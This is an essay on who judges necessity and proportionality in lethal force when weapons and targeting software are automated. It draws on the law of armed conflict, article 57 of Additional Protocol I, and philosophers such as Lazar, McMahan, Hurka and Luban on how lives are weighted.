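# Who decides when lethal force is necessary, and whose lives count for more, when force is automated

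## What must be judged before lethal force is used

Lethal force is force that is likely to kill. Soldiers and police officers use it, and so at times do private people defending themselves or others. Under both law and moral philosophy, all of them must justify using it. The justification usually includes the claims that nothing less harmful would have worked and that the killing secures enough good to warrant the harm. Both claims involve a judgement about whose lives to put at risk for whose sake. Usually the person holding the weapon, or an officer giving that person orders, has made this judgement. Armed forces now also have weapons that select their own targets after launch, and software that proposes targets to officers. As a result, people who design these systems or write standing orders do some of the judging, far from the killing, and some of it may not be done at all.

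### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes partly from law and partly from philosophy, and the two do not line up exactly.

Force is necessary only if no less harmful option would avert the threat well enough. A householder who can keep an intruder out by bolting the door may not shoot him. Force is proportionate only if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the good it secures. An owner who could stop a thief from taking an umbrella only by killing him must let him take it. Force can meet either requirement and fail the other. Killing the thief is necessary to keep the umbrella but grossly disproportionate. Shooting a murderous intruder may be proportionate, but it is unnecessary if bolting the door would keep him out.

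In the law of armed conflict (the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war, also called international humanitarian law), proportionality has a narrower meaning. It requires weighing the civilian harm expected from an attack against the expected military advantage. Levelling an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked army lorry would fail this test. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count as harm in the comparison, however many there are.

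Distinction is the rule that the parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may fire at a tank but not at a school bus. The rule is harder to apply when a target's status changes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while it carries them and is unlikely to be one at any other time. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender gains protection within seconds. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but not every attack in which civilians die. Where their deaths are a side effect of hitting a lawful target, the rule of proportionality applies.

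Philosophers also ask whether a killing wrongs the person killed. In *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, Jonathan Parry (2017) describes two familiar ways of justifying killing. One appeals to liability. People are liable if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to be harmed in defence of others. A gunman firing into a crowd is liable, and an officer who shoots him because nothing milder would work does not wrong him. The other is a lesser-evil justification, which holds that one may harm people who are not liable when doing so prevents much greater harm. Parry's example is a war that will kill some civilians as a side effect but save far more people from genocide. Those civilians keep their rights, so the good at stake must be much larger than the harm to override those rights.

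A person can be a lawful target without being morally liable to be killed. The law lets soldiers on both sides shoot at each other, whichever side is in the wrong. Philosophers whom Parry calls reductivists, including Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe, hold that the same moral principles govern killing in war and killing anywhere else. On their view, a soldier who fights off an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life, and an invader who kills him wrongs him even if the killing follows the rules of war.

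### What article 57 asks of an attacker

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns the legal principles into instructions. Its central provision for attackers is article 57. The ICRC considers the duties in that article to be customary law as well, which also binds states outside the treaty. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Jean-François Quéguiner, 2006) examines each of the article's duties with cases from wars.

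Article 57(2) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Quéguiner holds that an attack on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction, though he does not read the article as requiring certainty. He doubts that American forces met this standard in Iraq in 2003, when they reportedly targeted senior figures whose identity they had not firmly established.

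Planners must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river rather than on houses. Quéguiner argues that no state has to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but that a state that already has them must use them where practically possible.

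Under the rule of proportionality, planners must also refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article sets no figure for how much civilian harm a military advantage, such as destroying a bridge, can justify.

Article 57(2) imposes two further duties on attackers while an attack is being prepared or carried out. They must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In April 1999, NATO planners had already ordered several strikes on a convoy in Yugoslavia when they began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack after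 learning that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner remarks that the planners should have had these doubts before the first wave of strikes.

When attacking any of several targets would yield a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. If an army can disable a telephone network either by bombing the exchange in the city or by cutting the lines in open country, it has to cut the lines.

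The article thus applies necessity, in the sense given above, to both the choice of means and the choice of target. This requirement is narrower than the philosophers' version, since it protects civilians but not the soldiers under attack. The rule on choosing targets also applies only where the military advantage is similar, so only the ban on excessive harm can require a commander to accept a worse military result for the sake of fewer deaths.

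The article is less clear about who must judge. The duties to verify, to choose means and to refrain fall on those who plan or decide on an attack, but the duty to cancel an attack is not assigned to anyone in particular. Quéguiner takes it to bind everyone down to the crew that fires. Some states declared on joining the Protocol that certain precautions apply only at or above a given level of command. A speaker at the Sanremo roundtable on humanitarian law, in remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), saw no basis for that limit in the text. He said the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution.

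### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. According to the ICRC paper, after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match.

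The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines fit it, and so do the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The US Defense Department's definition, quoted in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is close to the ICRC's and expressly covers weapons that a supervising operator can override. Lundgren and Wood think such definitions are too broad to be of much use in debate, but narrow ones also have problems. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which adds the condition that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this still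 includes weapons built only to destroy equipment, since falling debris kills people too.

Two kinds of military technology fall outside the definition, although news reports often mention them alongside autonomous weapons. One is a drone that locks on to a target after a pilot has chosen it, which automates only the flight. The other is decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets to a person but does not apply force. If every human involved stopped acting, the software's recommendation would stay on the screen, whereas an autonomous weapon that was already switched on would still strike when something matched its profile. This test shows who or what triggers the force but not how much thought went into it, and an officer who approves each recommendation within seconds may be judging very little.

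The ICRC points out that users of autonomous weapons do not choose the particular person or object that will trigger a strike, and will probably not know when or where it will happen. This makes article 57 harder to apply, because users must compare civilian harm with military advantage before activation, after which no human step remains. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied with that comparison for every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That may be manageable on open sea with only warships in range, but it is very hard to see how anyone could do it in a city, where both the civilians nearby and the value of the target change by the hour.

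Such weapons have already killed people. Mines have done so for generations, and there are recent reports of drones doing so. A Ukrainian manufacturer has said that autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a 2024 test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). In July 2026, a Russian drone that picked its own final target killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian investigators' findings reported in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026).

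### Having a justification and being entitled to act on it

Everything so far concerns whether a killing has a justification. Whether a given person may carry it out is a separate question, and Parry gives a case where the two questions have different answers.

Suppose Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, and Rachel could stop her. Vicky, who is competent to decide, refuses Rachel's help. Angela is liable to defensive harm, and suppose also that Rachel would use the mildest force that would work and that it would be well in proportion to the threat. Parry judges that it would still be wrong for Rachel to defend Vicky against her will. He thinks Vicky has the exclusive right to decide whether and how anyone defends her interests, because they are the ones under attack. There is a potential justification for harming Angela, but Rachel lacks standing, the entitlement a particular agent needs to act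 on a justification.

As Parry presents them, reductivists cannot accommodate this, because they hold that once liability or a lesser evil justifies the harm, any capable agent with the right motives may inflict it. But they could try to explain the case by saying that Vicky's refusal weakens the justification itself, because a rescue she does not want benefits her less, which leaves less benefit to weigh against the harm to Angela.

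A small change to the story makes that reply look doubtful. Suppose Vicky refuses Rachel's help because she distrusts her, and asks a neighbour to do exactly what Rachel was about to do. Angela's conduct, her injury and the benefit to Vicky would all be the same, but only the neighbour may act. The difference must therefore lie in who is acting.

It is much less clear how far this applies to war. Vicky can speak for herself, but people under attack rarely all say the same thing, and the bystanders a bomb may kill have usually had no say. Philosophers also disagree about whether standing comes only from consent or could also come from, for example, superior expertise. Even with these questions unsettled, the case shows that a complete account of the harms and benefits can leave open who may act on it.

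Much of the argument for automated force is about accuracy. If a program estimated civilian harm and military advantage better than any officer, its output would be good evidence that a particular strike had a justification. But it would not establish that the program, the company that trained it or the officer who switched it on was entitled to act on that justification.

### Three questions in one decision

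People arguing about automated killing tend not to separate three questions: what the right trade-off is, who may decide it, and who is accountable for it. One of Quéguiner's examples raises all three. Commanders plan to halt an enemy army by destroying every bridge over a river. A tank driver, about to fire on a bridge, sees a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under it.

The tank driver is badly placed to judge whether destroying this bridge is worth these lives, because the bridge's military value depends on whether the others fall as well. A separate question is who has the standing to decide. Quéguiner argues that the driver must at least suspend the attack, either to let the civilians get away or to have the order confirmed. The driver can therefore halt the killing, while superiors keep the authority to confirm the order. If the tank fires and civilians die, some commentators would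 hold only those who gave the orders criminally responsible. Quéguiner disagrees, and would not excuse a driver who carried on in wilful blindness. He would also hold planners responsible for incompetence, negligence or bad faith, and intelligence services for unreliable information.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Rachel may be right about how much force Angela's attack warrants and still lack the standing to use it. A commander with full authority to order a strike may misjudge how many people are in the building. People can also be held accountable for choices they did not make. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and must remain accountable for that determination. With an autonomous weapon, the person held accountable may not have made the judgment. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on such weapons, suggests that the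 operator who activated the weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but grants that this can seem unfair when the weapon does something nobody predicted. A court could convict that operator without deciding whether anyone had the standing to delegate the choice to the weapon.

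## Why a judgement of necessity already puts weights on lives

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, gives reasons to doubt that whether a killing is necessary is a purely factual question. An officer asks whether anything milder would stop the threat, and the answer seems to depend on range, weapons and time. If those facts were enough, an expert or a good enough instrument could settle the matter, and only proportionality would call for a moral judgement. Lazar begins with the simplest account of necessity and revises it each time he finds a case it gets wrong.

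### How the simple view breaks down

On the simple view, force is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by harming the attacker less. Suppose the defender can stop his attacker by shooting her in the arm or in the leg. Either wound would hurt her equally, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should plainly aim for the arm, yet the simple view treats the two shots alike because it counts only harm to the attacker. Lazar argues that proportionality alone cannot explain why the leg shot is wrong. He adds nine more people whom the defender is protecting. With ten lives at stake, a risk to one bystander may well be proportionate, but the leg shot is still wrong because the arm shot would save the same ten people without that risk.

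Harm to everyone counts, but Lazar denies that it all counts equally. Suppose the leg shot would injure both the attacker and a bystander, but would do less total harm than the arm shot, which would injure only the attacker. If the defender had to minimise total harm, they would have to aim at the leg and wound someone who has nothing to do with the fight. Lazar avoids this result by having the defender minimise morally weighted harm, which counts harm more or less heavily according to who suffers it and how it comes about. This first correction to the account of necessity therefore already puts weights on people, before any question about odds or war arises.

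Lazar next judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender. Suppose a man shoots his attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. He did not need to kill her given all the facts, but he did given what he could reasonably have known. There is nearly always some spot where a bullet would disable an attacker without killing her, so a standard based on all the facts would forbid almost all lethal defence. Judging by the evidence also rules out reckless acts that happen to turn out well. If a defender with a clear shot at his attacker instead throws a grenade while a bystander is standing beside her, he has taken an unnecessary risk even if the grenade happens to kill nobody, because he must keep down the risk of weighted harm.

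Every option so far was certain to work, but real options differ in their chances of success, and Lazar thinks the simple view has the wrong structure for such cases. Suppose the defender can either disarm his attacker, breaking her rib, with a 0.5 chance of saving his own life, or shoot her dead, with a 0.9 chance. If any option that might avert the threat qualifies, he must disarm her, even if that had only a 0.1 chance of saving him, so this rule gives his life almost no weight.

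Setting a minimum chance of success does not fix this. Lazar considers a rule that lets the defender take the proportionate option most likely to succeed, and requires him to choose the least harmful option only among those at least as likely to succeed. This rule permits the defender to shoot, but it would still do so if disarming the attacker had a 0.85 probability of success. He could then kill her instead of breaking her rib to raise his chance of success by 0.05. If the attacker would grab a bystander as a shield, the rule would also permit endangering the bystander for any gain in the defender's odds, however small, as long as shooting remained proportionate. Lazar also considers requiring only a "similar" chance of success, but this just moves the cut-off, and the same kind of counterexample arises there.

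His final account sets no cut-off. Harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with every less harmful option, the extra protection for the people under threat justifies the extra risk of weighted harm. The defender must therefore ask whether an additional 0.4 chance of staying alive justifies killing the attacker rather than breaking her rib. The ordinary requirement of necessity raises the same question, because applying it means judging whether a milder option would do "well enough".

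### The same facts with different weights

Lazar writes each option as a pair, [harm inflicted, harm averted]. Between [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second option fails the necessity test because its extra unit of harm averts no further harm. The choice between [10, 10] and [15, 14] is less obvious. The second option averts 4 more units but inflicts 5 more, and Lazar rejects it too because one of those 5 units is superfluous.

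Both figures in Lazar's pairs already include the moral weights, so their effect is easy to miss. We can see it by treating the same numbers as raw harm and applying a weight afterwards. Suppose the force harms only attackers, and harm to them counts 0.7 times as much as harm to the people they threaten. The 5 extra units then count as 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. That is less than 4, so [15, 14] passes, even though the weapons, the odds and the injuries are the same as before.

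Any weight below 0.8 has this effect, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. Keeping the attackers at full weight and counting the people under threat at more than 1.25 does the same, because only the ratio between the weights matters. The milder option [10, 10] still passes Lazar's test too, since the test does not always select a single option. A defender may accept a greater risk to himself to spare his attacker.

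The options and their probabilities are at least partly matters of fact. Intelligence reports, ballistics and experience help establish what would work and whom it would hurt, but an officer can't use them to determine whether to count an attacker's injury at 0.7 or at 0.9. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka (2008) accepts that people may weight soldiers' lives, civilians' lives and political freedom differently, and so reach different verdicts even when they agree on the facts. Whoever sets the weights has therefore decided much of the question before anyone looks at the particular case. People also dispute which groups' lives may count for more.

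The weights depend partly on facts, since liability depends on conduct. Lazar also argues that the less sure a defender can be that the attack on him is unjust, the more the attacker's injuries must count. He thinks soldiers can usually be much less sure of this than private people defending themselves. But facts about an attacker's conduct don't determine how far liability should lower the weight of his injuries.

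The weights can decide a case without being expressed as numbers. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) describes soldiers who can save 100 civilians in either of two ways. They can kill the ten soldiers who are unjustly attacking them, with a 99 per cent chance of success. Or they can use a method that is certain to work and harms no attacker, but kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks killing the ten is clearly better.

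A plain count of expected deaths points the other way. Killing the attackers leads to eleven expected deaths, the ten attackers plus an average of one civilian from the 1 per cent chance of failure, while the alternative leads to two. If every civilian death counts as one, each attacker's death must count for less than a tenth for the total to support McMahan's verdict. McMahan himself reasons instead that the ten are liable and the two are not. He also holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, which would allow the attackers' lives to be discounted less. Still, anyone who shares his verdict gives the attackers' lives much less weight than the bystanders', even if they never state a weight.

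### Weights in the law

The law of armed conflict sets some of the weights. Lazar reads article 57 as discounting the interests of enemy soldiers almost entirely while giving extra weight to civilians, whichever side they belong to. He approves of the article's general approach but objects that its rule on choosing targets applies only when the targets offer a similar military advantage.

In his example, a commander must kill twenty elite enemy fighters in an apartment block that also houses fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill all the fighters and many of the civilians. Sniper teams would put no civilian at risk, but a few fighters would probably escape, enough that the two results would not count as similar. If the fighters matter enough to make shelling the block proportionate, Lazar says, the rule permits it, because any additional military advantage outweighs any additional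 civilian harm. He finds this implausible and thinks the snipers' much lower risk to civilians should rule the artillery out.

The duty to take all feasible precautions in the choice of means seems to fit the example better than the rule on targets, because the example has one target and two ways of attacking it. Lazar thinks that duty can be read in line with his account of necessity. On this reading, a commander must use the milder method unless the harsher one brings enough extra protection to justify its extra harm, in which case the milder method is not "feasible". The law can then require a commander to accept a worse military result even when the harsher method is proportionate. Lazar would reword the rule on targets to match.

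He concedes that open-ended trade-offs let unscrupulous commanders weigh in their own favour. But he answers that a strict rule also involves weighing, since it imposes one view of what civilian lives and military success are worth. That seems right, but there is still a case for strict rules, because a legislature might choose an imperfect weighting if it does not trust commanders to supply a better one during a battle.

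### How necessity leads to proportionality

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan writes that necessity compares an act of defence with other ways of averting the harm, including negotiation and retreat, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing. Hurka calls necessity a comparative version of proportionality, because judging it means weighing benefits against harms for the act and for each alternative, then comparing the results. Changing the weights given to those benefits and harms can therefore change both verdicts.

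Lazar argues that any harm that passes his test of necessity is also proportionate, provided the defender has at least one proportionate option. His test compares a harm with every less harmful option, which normally includes doing nothing. Killing the umbrella thief is necessary in the ordinary sense but not in Lazar's, because the owner could let the thief go, and saving an umbrella does not justify the extra harm.

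Force can be proportionate without being necessary. In the earlier example, the option with raw figures [15, 14] is proportionate if its weighted harm is no more than the 14 units it averts. It is necessary only if its extra weighted harm over [10, 10] is also no more than the 4 extra units it averts.

| Weight on harm to attackers | Weighted harm of [15, 14] | Extra weighted harm over [10, 10] | Proportionate? | Necessary? |
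|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 5 | No | No |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 4.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | Yes | Yes |

Lazar's proviso matters in unusual cases where every option is excessive. Suppose a woman is about to break a man's wrist, and he is standing on a pressure pad that will fire a lethal dart into her if he keeps his foot down, or a dart that will put her in hospital for a year if he lifts it. Lifting his foot protects him just as well and harms her less, so it satisfies necessity. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar concludes that the man should lift his foot as a lesser evil, but that this is not justified self-defence.

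Besides weighing harms, both tests require a decision about which benefits to count. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, gives the example of a war that would lift the world economy out of recession. He thinks this benefit, though real, cannot help to justify the killing, so in effect its weight is zero. He applies the same restriction to single attacks: testing a technology with civilian uses does not make an excessive tactic proportionate. Some benefits, such as deterring future aggressors, cannot justify a war by themselves but can add to the case once there is another just cause. Hurka suggests that deterrence may have done more to make Britain's war over the Falklands proportionate than recovering the islands did.

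McMahan questions the law's use of military advantage as the benefit to weigh against civilian deaths, because the value of an advantage depends on what it helps to achieve. When an army fighting for unjust aims gains ground, the result is bad, and he does not see how a bad result could make up for the deaths of civilians. On his view, most attacks by the unjust side that kill civilians are disproportionate, however useful they are militarily. The law counts military advantage for either side so that both can fight by the same rules, and McMahan thinks keeping it that way is probably the least bad choice for now. A legal finding that a strike was proportionate therefore does not establish that anything of moral value outweighed the deaths.

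### What to compare the killing with

"Doing nothing" does not fully specify what a war should be compared with. Hurka imagines a war that would kill 10,000 civilians while removing a dictator who would otherwise kill 100,000. Compared with leaving him in power, the war saves 90,000 people. But suppose a state considering a very destructive war for a trivial cause would otherwise fight an even worse one. Its war looks like an improvement on what would otherwise happen, but that surely cannot make it proportionate. Hurka therefore compares a war with the least beneficial alternative that morality permits.

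McMahan also finds a case against comparing the war with the least beneficial permitted alternative. That alternative might be to spend the time collecting debts from poor countries. Those countries' relief at not having to pay would then count in favour of the war and help to offset the deaths of bystanders, which seems arbitrary. In a later chapter in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan concludes that there is probably no general formula for choosing the comparison.

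Necessity raises a similar problem about whose alternatives to include. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes two people who could each stop the same attack. The first could do so by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and the second by inflicting three. If only each person's own options count, the first may inflict five units, but if everyone's options count, only three units are necessary and the first person should hold back. The article favours counting everyone's options, on the ground that defensive force is meant to avert harm, not to punish, so it should not matter who averts it. Someone who cannot know that help is coming may still act on the evidence they have.

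Lazar applies a related idea to armies. Three people under attack can each save themselves only by killing their own attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If each reasonably expects the others to shoot, each is permitted to shoot, but as a group they will have killed three people unnecessarily. Lazar thinks an army is a group of this kind, so whether an attack is necessary depends partly on the campaign it belongs to. In a legal dispute over care for civilians, military lawyers have wanted to judge it across a whole campaign, while the ICRC's representatives have wanted to judge it separately for each objective. Lazar thinks the military lawyers have a point, but he does not accept that restraint in one place can make up for excess in another.

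### Can lives and military advantage go on one scale?

An obvious objection to pairs such as [15, 14] is that a destroyed bridge and a dead child are not different amounts of the same thing, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. If there is no common scale, then saying that the advantage justifies the deaths may be no more meaningful than saying that a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

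McMahan accepts that many such comparisons are very imprecise, for instance between the deaths of many innocent people and the political freedoms of many more. He points out that some wars involve weighing lives against lives, as when an army fights to stop attacks on its own civilians and kills other civilians as a side effect. Even when only civilian lives are compared, the limits he calculates differ by a factor of about eighteen, depending on the assumptions. The most permissive assumptions he considers would allow soldiers to kill three enemy civilians for each fellow citizen they save. The most restrictive, which he finds more plausible, suggest that soldiers must save about six fellow citizens for each enemy civilian they kill.

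When goods differ in kind, the usual reply is that people can rank options without measuring them. Hurka calls political self-determination and death "irreducibly diverse" and knows of no deeper value that would measure both, so he relies on direct intuition, which he thinks is often good enough. For example, an air force may bomb a vital munitions factory even if a few civilians will unavoidably die, but it may not kill thousands for a trivial military goal. It would also have been wrong for NATO to defend Czechoslovakia against the 1968 Soviet invasion at the risk of global nuclear war. Between such extremes intuition is often unclear, but Hurka rejects the inference that what cannot be measured precisely cannot be measured at all.

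Lazar's test requires only that the options be ranked. A commander has to judge whether shelling the block is better or worse than sending in the snipers, all things considered, and can do that without numbers. Lazar says that precise probabilities are never available in practice and uses them only to illustrate. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can rank two things that share no scale, and legal scholars have the same debate about courts that balance constitutional principles against each other. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, defends the courts' method against the charge that such principles cannot be compared.

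The reply from ranking shows that these judgements are possible, but it does not make them factual. A commander who would destroy a bridge if two civilians would die, but not if twenty would, has set limits on how many lives the bridge is worth. Another commander, with the same intelligence and acting in equally good faith, might stop at five. If the objection were right and no ranking were correct, the facts would settle even less and more would depend on who was choosing.

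In *Unreliable Protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the legal rule of proportionality. The participants included 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute, as well as laypeople. Unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers were sensitive to the relevant factors, but *Unreliable Protection* reports that neither group's judgements converged to a reasonable degree. This is what one would expect if trained people agree on which considerations matter but not on how much weight to give each.

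The experts' disagreement makes it harder to leave the question to them, because they have no common view to apply. There may still be a right answer, and some of them may have given it. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, which would place more weight on the character of the person making the decision.

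## Whose lives may count for more

The military advantage that experts find hard to weigh against civilian deaths is often the safety of the attacker's own soldiers. For example, soldiers under fire from the roof of a building can call in artillery, which may destroy the building and kill everyone inside, or they can move closer, find out who is there and aim at the gunmen. Artillery is safer for the soldiers but much more dangerous for any families on the floors below.

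### Soldiers and enemy civilians

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, proposed a doctrine for fighting terrorism that ranks the people an army should protect. According to the philosopher David Luban's summary in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), it places a state's own civilians, and others under its effective control, ahead of its soldiers, and its soldiers ahead of civilians it does not control.

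Kasher and Yadlin give two reasons. A soldier is "a citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. And a state is responsible for people under its effective control, but not for bystanders who live among its enemies elsewhere. They defended the doctrine in The New York Review of Books (2009) after Israel's invasion of Gaza in 2008–2009. They agreed that an army must try to limit harm to civilians everywhere, and pointed to the leaflets and more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel had used in Gaza. But they held that once an army has made such efforts, the state cannot justify endangering its troops for the sake of civilians who are still there.

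McMahan (2010) argues in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that neither reason works. A soldier's life may be as precious as a civilian's, but that does not give it priority. To address the state's responsibility for its soldiers, he imagines a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. She has a special duty to protect him, but she cannot give him permission to shift the danger onto strangers. McMahan also rejects the reply that a state cannot demand so much sacrifice from its citizens, because any sacrifice too great to force on a country's own citizens for its defence is certainly too great to force on foreigners.

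The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer attacked the doctrine in 2009 with four versions of one story, which Luban retells. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army has to retake it. In the first version, the civilians inside are Israelis. In the second, they are American Jews who came to support Israel, and in the third, American Jews who came to protest its policies. In the fourth, they are Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields.

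Soldiers should run some risks to avoid killing the Israelis. It would be odd if they owed less to the American supporters because of their nationality, or less to the protesters because of their opinions. The villagers differ from the protesters only in being Lebanese, so Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers must take the same risks in all four cases. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* describes the resulting rule, which is that a commander should decide how much harm to civilians is acceptable as if those civilians were citizens of his own state.

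Kasher and Yadlin objected that the kibbutz is in Israel and so under Israeli control. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not control a place it has to attack. They also argued that warnings are not enough and that an army has to find out whether people have left, which will probably put soldiers at risk. In Vietnam, American forces warned civilians to leave areas that were to become "free fire zones", but some stayed because they were old or sick, or had nowhere to go.

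The political scientist Shlomo Avineri (2009) called it "preposterous" to expect an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of the people it is fighting to defend. Margalit and Walzer answered that a state must protect its own civilians from attacks by anyone, but foreign civilians only from its own attacks. This distinction narrows the dispute a good deal, because the soldiers in the opening example are deciding whether to shell the families in the building, not whether to rescue them.

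McMahan agrees that soldiers must accept risk, mainly because it is their job. Suppose a police officer can stop a gang from beating someone up either in a way that is safe for her but injures the victim, or in a way that leaves her with a lesser injury. McMahan thinks she should take the injury, though a passer-by would not have to. Another 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books objected that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts or reservists, for whom danger is not an occupational risk. McMahan replies that when a just war needs conscripts, most of them have a duty to serve anyway, and the risks come with the role. His second reason does not depend on the job. He thinks killing is worse than failing to save, and most people accept that you may not kill an innocent bystander even to save your own life.

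### How much risk soldiers owe

Luban compares tactics by their "risk transfer ratio", which is the extra risk that a safer tactic imposes on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. He applies it to Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans might have come out shooting.

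Luban supposes that shouting a warning gives Richards a 0.5 chance of injury if there are Germans in the cellar, and that without a warning the grenade is certain to injure any civilians there. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting exposes Richards to an average risk of 0.05. Luban compares this with the civilians' risk of 1, which is 20 times as high.

Strictly, the civilian side of the ratio should also reflect the chance that civilians are inside. If each of the other nine cellars holds one civilian, throwing without a warning injures an average of 0.9 civilians per cellar, so the ratio is 18 to 1. The correction makes little difference here, but it would matter if nine cellars in ten held Germans. Luban's method would then give about 2 to 1, which still counts against throwing without a warning, while the corrected ratio would be about 0.2 to 1.

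Luban argues that because all lives have equal worth, soldiers may not choose a tactic with a ratio above one. He thinks they should also accept some risks larger than those they spare civilians, because they are the source of the danger and because risk-taking is part of their profession's code of honour. The size of the risk matters too, so a 5 per cent chance of injury may be fair to ask of Richards, but 50 per cent would be beyond the call of duty.

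Luban gives no general figure for how much risk soldiers must take, but he rejects the argument that they may take less because the public at home will not tolerate military casualties. That argument would allow an army to kill more foreign civilians if its own nation were more faint-hearted.

Hurka takes an intermediate position. In a passage Luban quotes, he says common sense "calls for some partiality toward fellow citizens", though less than parents may show their children. On his view, an army may give its own civilians' deaths somewhat more weight than those of enemy civilians. But in *Proportionality and Necessity* he gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits, which favours the people the army would kill. *Preferring One's Own Civilians* (2014) also accepts limited partiality, but concludes that soldiers must take at least a non-trivial risk to reduce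 harm to foreign civilians.

Luban agrees that partiality is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a tourist abroad goes out of her way to help a compatriot in trouble. But he denies that it extends to the care people must take not to kill. Nobody may drive less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. Soldiers may choose to run heroic risks only for their own people, but the minimum risk they must accept is the same for everyone.

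### Duties to comrades and compatriots

Even if partiality cannot excuse careless fighting, Lazar argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that it helps to explain why an army may fight at all. If a small contribution to an unjust war were enough to make people liable to be killed, most adults in a modern state would be liable, because they vote and pay taxes. If liability requires a larger contribution, many of the soldiers a defending army has to kill are not liable. Lazar prefers the stricter standard, under which even a justified war kills many people who still have a right to life. War is then permissible only if something outweighs their rights.

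Part of what outweighs them, Lazar argues, is people's duty to protect their family, friends and comrades-in-arms. He calls such duties associative because they arise from these relationships. He thinks they can sometimes override strangers' rights not to be harmed. When a country is under attack, its soldiers carry out these duties on behalf of everyone whose loved ones are in danger. He does not rely on duties to compatriots as such, which are more contentious, and he denies that the argument permits intentionally killing noncombatants.

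Many soldiers seem to think in terms of loyalty. Lazar cites a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa. Apart from wanting to finish the task, they gave solidarity with the group and thoughts of home as their main reasons for fighting on. Lazar grants that morality might condemn such partiality as chauvinism.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* presents the objection that special duties should not be given this much force, because you can acquire them only within the limits set by other people's rights not to be harmed. If it would be wrong to destroy one stranger's leg to save another stranger's life, it would still be wrong after you took a job as the second stranger's bodyguard. You can promise to take a punch for him, because your body is yours to risk, but that promise cannot give you a right to harm someone else. On this view, a state's special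 responsibility to its citizens gives it no extra licence to harm foreigners.

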